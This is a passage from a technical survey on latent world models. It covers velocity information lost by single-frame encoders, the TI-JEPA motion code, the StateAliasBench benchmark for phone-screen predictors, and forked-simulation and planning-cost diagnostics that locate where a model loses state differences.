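The parameter d is called damping, although the block keeps more of its speed when d is higher. PushT sets it to 0, which removes all velocity at every step, so the block moves only while the pusher is pushing it. In *Replanning in Planar Pushing with Learned Dynamics*, a different team, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), measured how far the block travels in the second after the pusher receives the command to hold still. It travelled 4.6 pixels at the default setting and 130.1 pixels with d at 0.85.

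The branches diverged only because the paired test raised d to 1, which let the block slide without slowing down. LeWM was trained on data in which a block stays put when nothing pushes it, and it predicted that this block would too. A model with perfect information about velocity might well have made the same prediction. The ratio of 0.0087 may therefore reflect the unannounced change of physics as much as missing information in the code.

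Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the official benchmarks alone cannot reveal the problem. Other researchers have modified PushT to study motion. *Expert-Play Contouring Control* (Cho, Jung and colleagues, 2026) uses a slippery version in which the block coasts after a push. *DWM* (2026) adds a constant pull that makes the block slide even when the pusher is idle.

### Leakage between neighbouring frames

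The researchers also trained linear probes to read velocity from the codes of LeWM's official models for four benchmarks. They scored the probes by R², the share of the variation that a probe explains. A probe that has learned nothing scores about zero. Position probes scored 0.94 to 0.98, but every velocity probe scored slightly below zero.

An early version of this test had given the opposite answer. The researchers had divided the data by frame, so neighbouring frames from one episode could end up on both sides of the split between training and test data. Such frames look nearly the same and have nearly the same velocity. A probe could therefore do well by treating a test frame like its neighbour in the training data, and R² for velocity came out at about 0.86. Keeping each episode entirely on one side of the split removed the effect. (A leak like this is another possible explanation for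 the high correlations on Cube.)

Zhang and colleagues had a proof that one frame cannot show velocity, so they had reason to distrust a high score. In most audits, which have no such proof, a score of 0.86 would look like a discovery. Any probe on video or other sequential data should by default use a split by episode and a control probe trained on shuffled labels. Zhang and colleagues also used this control.

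The argument explains why probes on single codes fail, but the probes also failed on the codes of three consecutive frames. Three consecutive positions are enough to estimate velocity, and in smaller models that the same researchers trained with recurrent predictors, linear probes on three codes recovered it with correlations of 0.83 to 0.96. The failure on the official models doesn't prove that velocity is missing from their three-frame histories, because a linear probe can miss information that a non-linear predictor can use.

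### What a short history restores

In *LeHami*, Yalovetzky, Balestriero and LeCun (2026) tested this on a simulated pendulum with a motor. They trained a version of LeWM whose encoder takes one frame and whose predictor takes the codes of three. Even non-linear probes could not read the angular velocity from the encoder's code. After a single step of the predictor, a probe explained about 90% of the variation in velocity, which the predictor had recovered from the order of the three codes.

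Many predictors read a short history of frames. LeWM reads three frames on PushT and Cube but only one on a simple navigation task, and *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (2026) gives LeWM's predictor three frames on every task. For predictors that read several frames, the best prediction no longer averages over all velocities.

Encoding a single frame is still a problem when the goal includes a velocity. Yalovetzky and colleagues used a planner to try to bring the pendulum to a given angular velocity at a given moment. With the one-frame encoder, the planner succeeded in 18% of trials, compared with 24% when no torque was applied. The predictor could infer the pendulum's velocity, but the goal's code contained no velocity for the planner to aim for.

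An encoder that reads three frames can fix this, but only if it keeps track of their order. The researchers first tried one that gives the earliest and latest frames the same weight, a, and the middle frame a weight of b. Let θ be the pendulum's angle, ω its angular velocity and dt the time between frames. The three frames then show the angles θ − ω dt, θ and θ + ω dt, and the weighted average of the corresponding positions is

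(b + 2a cos(ω dt)) / (b + 2a) · (sin θ, cos θ).

Since cos(ω dt) is the same for ω and −ω, the two directions of swing get the same code. A probe could recover the speed from this code (R² = 0.92) but not the direction. The two inputs differ, since each contains the other's frames in reverse order, so this is encoder merging rather than aliasing. A paired test that compared only the latest frames would misclassify it as aliasing by the camera.

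| Encoder | Reached the goal velocity | Got the direction right |
|---|---|---|
| One frame | 18% | 66% |
| Three frames, symmetric weights | 47% | 65% |
| Three frames, independent weights | 80% | 96% |
| No torque applied | 24% | 68% |

The encoder with symmetric weights improved on the one-frame encoder only by getting the speed right more often. Its planner got the direction right slightly less often than a pendulum left to swing by itself.

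### A separate code for motion

Zhang and colleagues propose a repair, TI-JEPA, that divides the code into a *pose code*, computed from the current frame, and a *motion code*. A small network with no constant terms computes the motion code from the differences between the pose codes of the last three frames. If the three frames are identical, the differences are zero and so is the motion code.

The predictor receives the current pose code, motion code and action, and predicts both codes for the next step. This makes motion part of the training target, whereas LeWM uses earlier frames only as input. When the researchers applied the SIGReg penalty to both codes together instead of to the pose code alone, the representation collapsed.

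They tested it in three simulated environments where objects keep moving without a push. InertiaBall is a freely moving ball, Pendulum is a swinging rod, and CartPole is a pole hinged to a moving cart. The first three columns of numbers give the branch-separation ratio.

| Environment | One-frame model | Three-frame predictor | TI-JEPA | TI-JEPA's sign accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InertiaBall | 0.000 | 0.894 | 0.662 | 0.995 |
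| Pendulum | 0.000 | 1.117 | 1.071 | 0.625 |
| CartPole | 0.000 | 0.208 | 1.152 | 0.835 |

On InertiaBall and Pendulum, a predictor with an ordinary three-frame history separates the branches at least about as well as TI-JEPA. TI-JEPA has a clear advantage only on CartPole, where the cart and the pole affect each other's motion. On Pendulum, TI-JEPA's gap between the branches is almost exactly the right size, but it is in the wrong direction in three of the eight pairs.

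### Counting the frames that each model reads

Zhang and colleagues then gave the models a planning task, which was to reach a target and stop there. When the planner could replan as it went along, TI-JEPA finished closer to the goal than the one-frame model in all three environments. The distance was 23% smaller on InertiaBall, 55% on Pendulum and 64% on CartPole. (An earlier version of the task had allowed such large actions that a planner with no information about velocity could succeed by force, so the researchers limited the actions.)

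How well TI-JEPA appears to perform depends heavily on the model it is compared with. The researchers first compared it with a model whose predictor reads three frames, and TI-JEPA looked worse. They judged this a false negative because the three frames already supplied the velocity that TI-JEPA's motion code was supposed to add. They therefore made the one-frame model their main baseline and described its memory as matched to TI-JEPA's.

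Their diagnosis is partly right. A model with a three-frame history already has access to velocity, so comparing TI-JEPA with it cannot show whether that access helps. But the new comparison, with a one-frame model, gives TI-JEPA more frames than its competitor. Its predictor receives only current codes, but one of those codes summarises three frames. Testing whether a separate motion code is better than an ordinary history requires giving both models the same frames. An auditor should count every frame that can influence the output, wherever it enters the model.

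Zhang and colleagues also report planning results for the three-frame predictor, from a separate set of runs. The table gives the average final distance to the goal, so lower is better.

| Environment | Planner given the true velocity | Three-frame predictor | TI-JEPA | Recurrent predictor, two training runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InertiaBall | 0.275 | 0.234 | 0.276 | 0.209 and 0.215 |
| Pendulum | 0.081 | 0.153 | 0.175 | 0.134 and 0.188 |
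| CartPole | 0.106 | 0.240 | 0.175 | 0.237 and 0.235 |

With equal access to frames, TI-JEPA outperforms the three-frame predictor only on CartPole, where it reached the goal in 20% of trials and the predictor in 11%. On Pendulum, the predictor reached the goal in 41% of trials and TI-JEPA in 27%. The InertiaBall results are weak evidence about velocity, since the planner that received the true velocity did no better than the others. The large improvements over the one-frame model show that velocity helps planning, as expected, but only the CartPole result supports TI-JEPA's particular way of providing it.

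The last column shows another remedy, a recurrent network, which carries a running summary from step to step and so can in principle remember any number of past frames. World models such as PlaNet and Dreamer use a summary like this as their state, so the proof about single frames doesn't apply to them. Zhang and colleagues tried a more modest version, a recurrent predictor that reads the same three frames while the encoder still reads one. Its results vary a lot between training runs, with a separation ratio on CartPole of 0.689 in one run and 0.091 in the other. Zhang and colleagues didn't retrain TI-JEPA for this comparison, so it's unclear whether its lead on CartPole would hold in a second run.

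The planning results also don't extend to PushT. In the standard version, every model moved the block only 1 to 4 pixels, while the expert moved it about 120.

### Branches that separate in the wrong direction

Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints and very little friction, is the only one of the four official benchmarks whose physics really tests the argument. Zhang and colleagues trained new models on it with LeWM's architecture and ran the paired test on 80 pairs. The separation ratio was 0.057 for the three-frame predictor and 2.166 for TI-JEPA. They call this 38-fold difference TI-JEPA's largest margin in the paper.

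Flipping the velocity changes TI-JEPA's predictions a lot, but these results don't suggest that it changes them correctly. The ratio of 2.166 means that the model's branches ended up more than twice as far apart as the real ones. TI-JEPA got the direction right in 42 of 80 pairs (52.5%), about what chance would give. The three-frame predictor barely separated the branches but predicted positions far more accurately, with a mean squared error of 0.041 against TI-JEPA's 0.230.

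The CartPole results were even stranger when the researchers replaced their small network with LeWM's architecture. A probe could now read velocity from TI-JEPA's motion code with a correlation of 0.91 in both training runs, yet sign accuracy was 0.213 and 0.227. With 150 pairs, guessing would score between 0.42 and 0.58 about 95% of the time, so something is reversing the direction, although Zhang and colleagues suggest that noise may be responsible. They also mention an unresolved problem with the sign convention. A scoring error would fit with TI-JEPA's position error, which was lower than the one-frame model's in both runs. If the scores are correct, the code contains the velocity but the predictor reverses its sign.

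The separation ratio cannot reveal any of this because it discards direction. A signed version would project the model's gap onto the real one:

(D̂ · D) / |D|².

The signed ratio equals 1 when the model's gap is correct, 0 when there is no gap, and −1 when the gap has the right size but points the opposite way. A model that separated every pair by the right distance but chose the direction at random would score a perfect 1 on the ordinary ratio but average close to 0 on the signed one.

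## Identical phone screens with different hidden states

Two or three consecutive frames are enough to recover a moving object's velocity, but an action on a phone can change something that the next few screens don't show. The change may not matter until many steps later. Suppose someone moves a file to another folder and then opens that folder's search page. The page looks the same whether or not the move succeeded, but searching for the file gives different results.

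Liu and colleagues built StateAliasBench from cases like this to test world models that predict a phone's next screen. They call the problem "state aliasing". Wang and colleagues also use the term for models that lose a critical feature in compression or fail to combine their history correctly. The screens in StateAliasBench match exactly, so its cases are examples of observation aliasing.

### Models that predict the next screen

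An agent that operates a phone can use a world model to preview an action, such as a payment or a deletion, before taking it. Liu and colleagues tested three such models, each with about 8 billion parameters. The model in *Code2World* (Zheng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) receives a screenshot, an action and the task's goal, and writes the next screen as web code for a browser to display. gWorld, from *Generative Visual Code Mobile World Models* (Koh, Han and colleagues, 2026), also writes web code but doesn't receive the goal. MobileWorld-TEXT, from *How Mobile World Model Guides GUI Agents?* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), describes the next screen in words.

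Code2World and gWorld had done well on the usual tests. An AI judge gave Code2World 94 out of 100 for predicting screens that follow from the action, and a panel of three AI judges accepted 75% of gWorld's predictions. But the judges saw only the current screen, the action and the predicted screen. In the file example, they could reasonably accept either search result, so a model could score well while getting every case like this wrong. Koh and colleagues treat the screenshot as the state of a Markov decision process, which assumes that the screenshot contains everything that affects what happens next.

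### A strict pair

A *strict pair* consists of two real histories on an Android device that end on the same screen. The next action is also the same, but the hidden states differ and so do the outcomes. One of the recorded pairs works like this:

| | Branch A | Branch B |
|---|---|---|
| History | Starts moving a file and confirms | Starts moving the same file and cancels |
| Current screen | Search page of the destination folder | The same |
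| Next action | Search for the file | The same |
| Hidden state | The file is in the destination folder | The file is still in its old folder |
| Verified outcome | The search finds the file | The search does not find it |

The outcomes have to differ in the fact under test. A stray difference in pixels doesn't count.

The benchmark has 800 strict pairs, built from 25 templates. Each template is a recipe for two histories that lead to the same screen. There are 200 pairs for each of four kinds of hidden state:

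- Files (nine templates). The hidden state is where a file exists after someone copies, moves or deletes it. In some templates a decoy file undergoes the opposite operation.
- Clipboard (five templates). The hidden state is the text that "paste" will insert. One template changes the source text after the copy, which should make no difference.
- Ordered lists (five templates). The hidden state is the order of songs in a queue or playlist. In one template, two playlists of ten songs differ only in the order of the last two, which are out of view.
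- Timers (six templates). The hidden state is whether a timer is running and how much time it has left.

Two inputs can differ even when the screenshots match, for instance in the wording of the goal. Liu and colleagues therefore computed a SHA-256 hash of the complete preprocessed input to each model. This hash is a short fingerprint that in practice changes if anything in the input changes. The hashes matched for all 800 pairs in all three models, so the test doesn't need a threshold for how close two codes must be to count as the same.

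The timers needed extra care because a phone's screen shows the time. The researchers set the device's clock directly instead of waiting, so both branches showed the same time and then moved forward by the same amount.

The hidden states and outcomes come from device records that the models never receive. The 150 replays described earlier covered one pair from each template, so they would probably have revealed an unstable template.

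### The error that no screen-only model can avoid

*Log loss* scores a forecast by the probability p it assigned to the actual outcome. The loss is −log₂ p bits, so it is 0 bits when p is 1 and 1 bit when p is 1/2.

Let P₁ and P₂ be the true probabilities of the possible next screens after the two histories, and let w₁ and w₂ be the shares of cases in which each history occurs. A model that receives only the screen and the action must give the same forecast q for both. Compared with the best forecaster who knows the history, its average excess loss is

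w₁ D(P₁ ‖ q) + w₂ D(P₂ ‖ q).

Here D(P ‖ q) = Σₓ P(x) log₂(P(x) / q(x)) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the extra loss from forecasting q when the true probabilities are P. Now let M = w₁P₁ + w₂P₂ be the mixture of the two futures. Since P(x)/q(x) is P(x)/M(x) times M(x)/q(x), each logarithm splits into a sum, and the excess loss becomes

w₁ D(P₁ ‖ M) + w₂ D(P₂ ‖ M) + D(M ‖ q).

Only D(M ‖ q) depends on the forecast. It is never negative, and it is zero only when q = M. The rest is the *Jensen-Shannon divergence* of the two futures, which is the least possible excess loss. A bigger network or more training data cannot reduce it while the input stays the same. Nielsen (2021), in *On a Variational Definition for the Jensen-Shannon Symmetrization of Distances*, proves the same result for equal weights and traces the idea to Robin Sibson's 1969 work.

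Suppose the two histories are equally common, and the search always finds the file after one and never after the other. The best shared forecast gives each result a probability of one half. It loses one bit in each branch, while a forecaster who knows the history loses nothing, so the unavoidable excess is exactly one bit, the maximum for two equally likely histories. The excess stays the same if incidental details of the next screen vary, as long as no screen could follow both histories.

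The unavoidable excess is smaller when one history is much more common. If people complete the move nine times out of ten, the best shared forecast is 90% for "found" and the excess is about 0.47 bits. StateAliasBench gives the two branches equal weight, so it doesn't measure how large the excess is in everyday use.

### Why both branches have to be right

A model can get one branch of a pair right without distinguishing the two states. For example, if it always predicts that the search finds the file, it is right in every branch where the file has moved. The benchmark's main score, *PairCorrect*, therefore counts a pair only if the model predicts both outcomes correctly. A second score, *BranchExact*, scores each branch separately.

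A deterministic model that receives only the screen and action gives the same prediction for both branches. The correct outcomes differ, so at least one prediction is wrong and PairCorrect is zero on every pair. This zero follows from how the researchers built the pairs, as does the zero separation ratio of one-frame models in the velocity test, and Liu and colleagues say that it doesn't rank the models. A model that wasn't deterministic could score above zero. For example, if it tossed a separate coin for each branch, it would get a quarter of the file pairs right.

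BranchExact is more informative here, because a deterministic screen-only model can score up to 50%. On the file pairs, a model that always gave the same answer would score 50%. Code2World scored 34%, gWorld 43% and MobileWorld-TEXT 12%, so all three made mistakes that the missing history doesn't explain.

### Missing information and the model's own error

Liu and colleagues separate these two sources of error with a formula. Let H be the full history, O′ the next screen, and C everything the model receives, which is the screen, the action and anything extra computed from the history. Let p(· | C) be the best possible forecast from C, and q(· | C) the model's actual forecast. Compared with the best forecast from the full history, the model's excess loss is

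I(H; O′ | C) + E[D(p(· | C) ‖ q(· | C))].

The missing information is the mutual information I(H; O′ | C), which measures how much the history H could still reveal about the next screen O′ once C is known. The expected divergence is the model's own error, measured by how far its forecast falls short of the best one from the same input.

For a model that sees only the screen, the missing information for a single pair is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Suppose the model forecasts "found" with 90% confidence when both results are equally likely. Its average loss is about 1.74 bits, of which 1 bit is missing information and 0.74 bits is overconfidence. Giving the model the complete history removes the missing information, but the model can still use the history badly.

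StateAliasBench counts right and wrong answers, so it doesn't measure either quantity in bits. It can still show roughly where errors arise, because the researchers gave the same three models different amounts of information without retraining them.

### Results with history, memory and the true state

The table gives PairCorrect, averaged over the four kinds of hidden state.

| Added to the usual input | Code2World | gWorld | MobileWorld-TEXT |
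|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The whole history | 16% | 15% | 5% |
| A state that a general model infers from the whole history | 13% | 20% | 18% |
| A state that the same model infers from an agent's memory (four versions) | 20–35% | 24–37% | 19–31% |
| A state from an estimator trained for the purpose | 77% | 76% | 60% |
| The true state | 87% | 89% | 70% |

When the models are given the true state, their input contains everything relevant, so the remaining failures come from the models or from how the researchers convert the state into a prompt. These failures are concentrated in particular tasks. Code2World and gWorld got at least 98% of clipboard and timer pairs right, but only 62% and 68% of the ordered lists, where they have to reproduce every item in order.

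The whole history also contains the necessary information, yet it helped much less, and mainly with the clipboard, where the answer is text that appears in the history. Code2World got 51% of those pairs right and gWorld 46%. None of the three models got a single timer pair right, and none got more than 1% of the ordered lists. These tasks require working out a state from several steps, such as subtracting the elapsed time from a timer. The developers had trained the models on single steps, though, so long histories were unfamiliar input. A model trained on histories might do much better.

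The memory systems come from agents that keep notes as they carry out tasks on a phone. A general model, Qwen3-VL-8B, read the notes and wrote down the current state, which then went into the world model's prompt. Mobile-Agent-v2 produced the best notes, but even with these, Qwen3-VL-8B recovered both states exactly in only 27% of pairs. PairCorrect was higher, at 31 to 37%, because the next screen often depends on only part of the state. For instance, predicting whether a timer has gone off doesn't require the exact number of seconds left.

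The trained estimator shows that the histories contain enough information to do far better. With only 2 billion parameters, it recovered both states in 15% of pairs before training and in 85% after training on 2,538 labelled examples. It receives an instruction that names the facts to recover, such as whether a certain file exists in a certain folder. This makes the job easier, because someone has already decided what might be hidden. Liu and colleagues also tested it on ten kinds of hidden state absent from its training, including microphone permissions and the default app for images. Given a suitable question for each, it recovered both states in nine of the ten.

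The scoring seems reliable. Two people independently checked 320 predictions and agreed on all of them, and their verdicts matched the automatic scorer's on 313.

### Remembering an operation but not its effect

Notes can fail because they leave out an important event, or because they record it but still lead to the wrong state. To tell these failures apart, Liu and colleagues built 100 pairs of histories with two files, a target and a decoy. Both histories in a pair contain the same operations, some successful and some cancelled, but the files swap roles, so if the target moved in one history, the decoy moved in the other.

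The reader gave the same state for the target in both histories in 50 to 59 of the 100 pairs, whether it used the whole history or one of three kinds of notes. It got both states right in at most two pairs. In one case, someone cancelled the copying of the target and copied the decoy elsewhere. The notes from Mobile-Agent-v2 recorded both facts correctly, but the reader wrongly concluded that the target was in the destination folder and no longer in the original one.

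The reader often got the target's state wrong even when the final notes explicitly recorded what had happened to both files. It did so in 42 of 51 such cases with Mobile-Agent-v2's notes, and in 81 of 105 with those of another system, MemGUI-ConAct. These errors come from the reader's reasoning, since the notes contained the answer. The reader, Qwen3-VL-8B, is a small model by current standards, and a stronger one might make far fewer of them.

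### Hidden state in ordinary phone tasks

StateAliasBench contains only cases where hidden state matters, so it cannot show how often such cases arise. Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026) give some indication in *GUI-CC*. They fed each model's predicted screens back in as its next input and classified 200 failed runs from two general models, GPT-5.5 and GPT Image 2. About 25% of the failures were mainly due to inconsistent context, such as a saved item that disappeared. Another 42% came from not knowing how apps behave, and 33% from small early errors that grew.

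Adding up to three earlier steps to the input had mixed effects. When GPT-5.5 simulated a phone for an agent, the agent's progress through its tasks rose from 51% to 71%. But when the models followed recorded sequences of real actions, GPT-5.5's predicted screens supported only about the first 15% of each sequence, with or without the earlier steps. Code2World's score for preserving context rose from 22 to 38 out of 100, but the share of each sequence that its screens supported rose only from 9.1% to 9.5%.

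Liu and colleagues also measured how much the estimated hidden state helps agents on AndroidWorld, a set of 116 tasks on a simulated phone. An agent based on GPT-5.4 completed 68 tasks with Code2World's previews, and 70 or 71 when those previews also used the estimated state. An agent based on Qwen3-VL-8B completed 52 without the state and 55 with it. These improvements are small, and it is unclear how much evidence the three repeat runs add, since each agent's score without the state was the same every time.

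One of the additional successes shows how a wrong preview can make the agent fail. The agent had to delete q2a8_banana.mp3 but deleted q2a8_fancy_banana.mp3 by mistake. It then considered searching for the target file. Without the hidden state, Code2World's preview of the search left out that file, and the agent later declared the task complete without deleting it. With the state, the preview showed the file, and the agent went on to delete it.

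Some newer simulators use more than the current screen. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) predicts from the whole interaction history. In *From Traces to Agentic Worlds*, Long, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a system that also keeps an explicit record of the current state. After each action, a language model proposes the next observation and any lasting changes, and a separate program checks the changes before adding them to the record. If the agent deletes a file and the command prints nothing, the system can still record that the file is gone. If a file is missing from the record, the system treats it as unknown, not as absent. Long and colleagues tested the system on two text-based games by replaying an agent's actions from the simulation in the real game. More of these actions remained valid with their system than with ordinary prompting.

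## Forked simulations that show where a difference is lost

In StateAliasBench the two screens match exactly, so the difference between the hidden states is lost before the model receives any input. In other systems it can be lost later, in the encoder, the predictor or the planner's choice. *Counterfactual Action Evaluation, Observation Bottlenecks, and Representation Geometry* (Subramanian, 2026) looks for where this happens by copying a simulator's complete state, applying a different action to each copy, and following the difference through the particles, the image, the latent code and the prediction.

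A fork copies one state and applies different actions to each copy, so that their futures differ from the start, then checks whether the codes of those futures differ too. This reverses the usual audit, which applies the same actions to two states that share a code and checks whether their futures differ. Forking also produces merged pairs without a search whenever the two copies end in different states that look the same.

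### Copying a soft body

The simulator represents a soft disk or bar as a set of particles in two dimensions. An action sets the center and force of a push, and the action changes every three observations. Each observation is a 64 × 64 grid that records the material's density and its velocity in two directions, so a single observation shows motion. The renderer rounds each particle's position to the nearest pixel, compresses the velocities and stores every value as one of 256 levels.

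The model is a JEPA with fewer than 900,000 trainable parameters. Its encoder turns an observation into a code z of 128 numbers, and its predictor g uses z and an action to predict the next code. A slowly updated copy of the encoder, f, encodes the real outcomes.

A fork is valid only if the two copies start identical. Subramanian saves each particle's position, velocity, local velocity field, deformation and material. Other simulators keep more in memory, so *Do-JEPA* (Resani and Shi, 2026) also saves cached contact information and the state of the random-number generator, after which a repeated branch matches the original exactly. Both copies should also run on the same machine. A local replay of Subramanian's 2,000 episodes reproduced all 393 million pixel values, but an earlier replay on Linux did not match the original images exactly.

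One copy receives the recorded action a, and the other receives an action a′ from a different episode. Let F(s, a) be the state that follows s under a, R the renderer and d the length of the code. The *target contrast* and the *predictor contrast* are

D_target = ‖f(R(F(s, a))) − f(R(F(s, a′)))‖² / d, and

D_pred = ‖g(z, a) − g(z, a′)‖² / d.

The target contrast measures how far apart the two real outcomes are after rendering and encoding, and the predictor plays no part in it. The predictor contrast uses the same starting code on both sides, so it isolates the predictor's response to the action. Together with the particles and the images, these measures locate the loss:

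| What the fork shows | Where the difference disappears |
|---|---|
| The particles end in the same state | Physics |
| The particles differ but the images match | Observation |
| The images differ but the codes match | Encoder |
| The codes of the real outcomes differ but the predicted codes match | Predictor |

### Differences smaller than a pixel

In 41.5% of 3,000 one-step forks, the two images were identical although the particles had moved differently. The typical difference in position was 0.00075 of a pixel. In another 48.5% of the forks, the velocity channels differed but the density channel was the same, and in about 10% the density differed.

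Waiting longer helped only a little. After five steps the typical difference in position was about five times as large, but 33% of the image pairs were still identical. The simulator's damping removes nearly half the velocity between observations, so the effect of a push fades quickly.

The encoder lost very little by comparison. Subramanian measured codes for two copies of the model, trained from different random seeds, and set aside forks with a target contrast of 10⁻⁸ or less. For the first seed, 1,246 of these 1,273 forks had identical images, so the encoder merged only 27 of the 1,754 pairs whose images differed. The same subtraction gives 10 for the second seed. The threshold is very strict, though, and codes that differ by more than this may still be too close for a planner to use.

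### A predictor that hardly responds to actions

To test the predictor fairly, Subramanian took the forks whose images differed and kept the one-third with the largest differences, which left 579 forks. The table gives medians for these.

| Measure | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|
| Target contrast | 0.000413 | 0.000135 |
| Predictor contrast | 0.00000214 | 0.00000304 |
| Predictor contrast ÷ target contrast | 0.0051 | 0.0217 |
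| The same ratio, adjusted for the spread of the codes | 0.0027 | 0.0116 |
| Response to a shifted code ÷ response to a changed action | 189.5 | 53.2 |

The contrasts are squared distances, so their ratios exaggerate how much closer together the predicted codes were. Without the squaring, the predicted codes were about 7% and 15% as far apart as the codes of the real outcomes. That is still a very weak response to differences plainly visible in the images.

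The predictor's outputs varied more than the real codes did, so adjusting for the spread made the gap larger. The predictor's small contrast therefore wasn't due to its outputs all lying close together.

For the last row, Subramanian kept the action fixed and shifted the current code z in a random direction by the distance between the codes of the two real outcomes. The predictor's output changed 190 and 53 times as much in squared distance as when the action changed, or about 14 and 7 times as much in plain distance. The predictor therefore responds to the state but hardly to the action.

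Multiplying the third and fifth rows gives roughly 1 for both seeds, so a shift in the input code comes out of the predictor at about its original size. A predictor that returned its current code unchanged would do the same, so this result does not show that the predictor has learned how states develop.

Training put little pressure on the predictor to use the action, because even perfect use could have removed very little of its error. The average one-step error was about 0.07, more than a hundred times the typical target contrast even in the visible forks. The fault doesn't show up in latent prediction error. When Subramanian supplied the wrong action at moments when the command changed, the error moved by less than 0.04% in each of four trained models, and in one of them it fell. Models trained without action input had a lower ten-step error in two of four matched comparisons.

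Forks can also provide the missing incentive during training. Resani and Shi run a saved state forward under an action and again under a reference action, usually doing nothing, and train the model to predict the difference between the two resulting codes. Their control model was trained on the same branches as separate examples, without the comparison. On LeWM, adding the comparison lowered the error in predicted effects by 28.4%. It made ordinary predictions less accurate when they trained the model from scratch, but not when they fine-tuned an existing one.

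### Stiffness that nobody could recover

The soft bodies came in three degrees of stiffness. Simple classifiers predicted stiffness from Subramanian's codes with 30 to 39% accuracy, compared with 33.5% for always giving the same answer. An auditor might conclude that the encoder had discarded stiffness.

Subramanian then tested the same kinds of classifier on the data the codes came from. They scored 32.5 to 34% on the full-resolution images and 28.5 to 39.5% on the particles' positions, velocities and deformations. A small neural network given the material parameters themselves scored 100%. Because the classifiers could not find stiffness in the encoder's input, their failure to find it in the output is not evidence against the encoder.

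Stiffness may have left a trace that the classifiers missed. A linear classifier scored only 66.5% even when given the parameters that define stiffness, so a weak classifier can miss information that is present. Some classifiers given image histories also failed an easy control task, telling disks from bars, so their failure on stiffness is uninformative. Classifiers given particle histories passed the control but still did no better than chance on stiffness.

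The pushes were probably too weak and brief to reveal how each material resists them. A more direct test would be to copy a state, change only the copy's stiffness, and push both identically, increasing the force and duration until their shapes differed.

The study uses one two-dimensional simulator with strong damping and measures codes from only two trained models. It doesn't include planning, so it cannot show whether a stronger response to actions would lead to better decisions.

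### Three hundred plans from one start

Min, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, extend the fork to the planner's choice of plan. They restore one simulator state many times and run a different candidate plan from it each time. Their four tasks are PushT, Reacher (moving an arm into a target posture), TwoRoom (reaching a point in another room through a doorway) and Cube (moving a cube to a target position with a robot arm).

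Each task has 64 starts. For each start, LeWM's planner proposes 300 candidate plans, each 25 simulator steps long. The researchers rank the plans by the physical error left at the end, such as the cube's distance from its target, and compare that ranking with rankings by two costs. Cost P, which the planner uses, is the distance from the predicted code to the goal's code. Cost E replaces the predicted code with the encoder's code for the actual outcome, so it shows how well the planner could rank the plans if its predictions were perfect.

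For LeWM, the table gives the correlation between each cost's ranking and the physical ranking, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

| Task | Cost P (predicted outcome) | Cost E (real outcome) |
|---|---|---|
| PushT | 0.193 | 0.631 |
| TwoRoom | 0.060 | 0.300 |
| Reacher | 0.464 | 0.975 |
| Cube | 0.020 | 0.033 |

On Reacher, the codes of the real outcomes rank the plans almost perfectly, so nearly all of the loss comes from the predictor. Much of the loss on PushT also comes from the predictor. On Cube, perfect predictions would not help, because the distance between codes has almost no relation to the cube's distance from its target. The result on TwoRoom is less clear, because cost E ranked the full set of plans better than cost P did, but its 30 top-ranked plans were not reliably better than P's.

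The PushT and Cube results also held for four other models, including DINO-WM and DreamerV3. On PushT, cost E improved both the ranking and the best 30 plans for all five models, but on Cube it improved neither for any model. Ties between plans don't explain the Cube result. In a later set of 256 starts, 155 had no ties, and the correlations for E were still between −0.062 and 0.064.

*PhyLatent* (Zeng, Ren and colleagues, 2026) shows both kinds of fault in individual Cube episodes. In one, LeWM chose a plan that left the cube 10 cm from its target, while another candidate would have brought it to within 1.5 cm. The encoder placed the real outcome of the chosen plan closer to the goal, with a cost of 207 against 345 for the better candidate, so even perfect prediction would have led to the wrong choice. In another episode, the costs of the real outcomes correctly favored a better plan, at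 81, over the chosen one, at 227, but the predictor reversed the order by giving them costs of 55 and 3.

### A good code with a bad distance

A poor ranking under cost E can mean that the code lacks the necessary information, or that straight-line distance is a poor way to compare codes. *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (You, Tao and colleagues, 2026) separates these explanations by changing only how distance is measured.

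In TwoRoom, the image depends only on the agent's position. When You and colleagues mapped LeWM's codes by their nearest neighbors, they recovered the layout of both rooms, so the codes had kept the position. But the codes seem to lie on a curved surface, and the codes of two distant positions can be close in a straight line through the space around it. The planner then gets stuck at positions that are far from the goal but have codes close to the goal's.

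The alternative method links each training code to its near neighbors and measures the shortest path along these links. With the same encoder and predictor, it raised success on the most distant TwoRoom goals from 27% to 95%. The fault was therefore mainly in the decision rule, and retraining the encoder would have targeted the wrong part. The path distance also helped when the simulator replaced the predictor, so it was not just compensating for bad predictions.

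On Cube, it raised success on the most distant goals by 16 percentage points, so part of the failure there must also come from the distance. Many trials still failed, so this result doesn't rule out the encoder as another cause.

### Large errors that leave the choice unchanged

Suppose two plans really end at positions 1 and 2 on a line, and the goal is at 0. A model that predicts 11 and 12 has an average squared error of 100 but chooses the right plan. A model that predicts 2 and 1 has an average squared error of only 1 but chooses the wrong plan.

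Min and colleagues divide prediction error accordingly. Let pⱼ be the predicted code for plan j and zⱼ the code of its real outcome, with averages p̄ and z̄ over all the plans from one start. Then the average of ‖pⱼ − zⱼ‖² equals

‖p̄ − z̄‖² + the average of ‖(pⱼ − p̄) − (zⱼ − z̄)‖².

The *center error*, ‖p̄ − z̄‖², is common to all the plans. The rest is the *response error*, which measures mistakes about how the plans differ. The model that predicts 11 and 12 has only center error, and the model that predicts 2 and 1 has only response error. A model with only center error can still pick the wrong plan, as one that predicts −2 and −1 does.

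The researchers tested the four other models on the four tasks, with 256 new starts per task. Center error was larger than response error in 14 of the 16 combinations. Yet in six of those 14, correcting only the response error improved both the ranking and the best 30 plans more than correcting only the center error did. Correcting only the center error was not clearly better on both measures in any combination. In a separate experiment that carried out the average of LeWM's 30 best plans, though, correcting the center error worked better on PushT and Reacher, so there is no general rule about which error to correct first.

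These corrections use the real outcomes, which no planner has in advance. All the models also scored plans from LeWM's planner, and their own planners might have proposed different ones.

### The direction of the response

Subramanian's ratios compare only sizes, as he acknowledges. Min and colleagues also measure direction. Let g be the size of the predicted response divided by the size of the real one, and c the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The response error, divided by the squared size of the real response, is

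Q = 1 + g² − 2gc = (1 − c²) + (g − c)².

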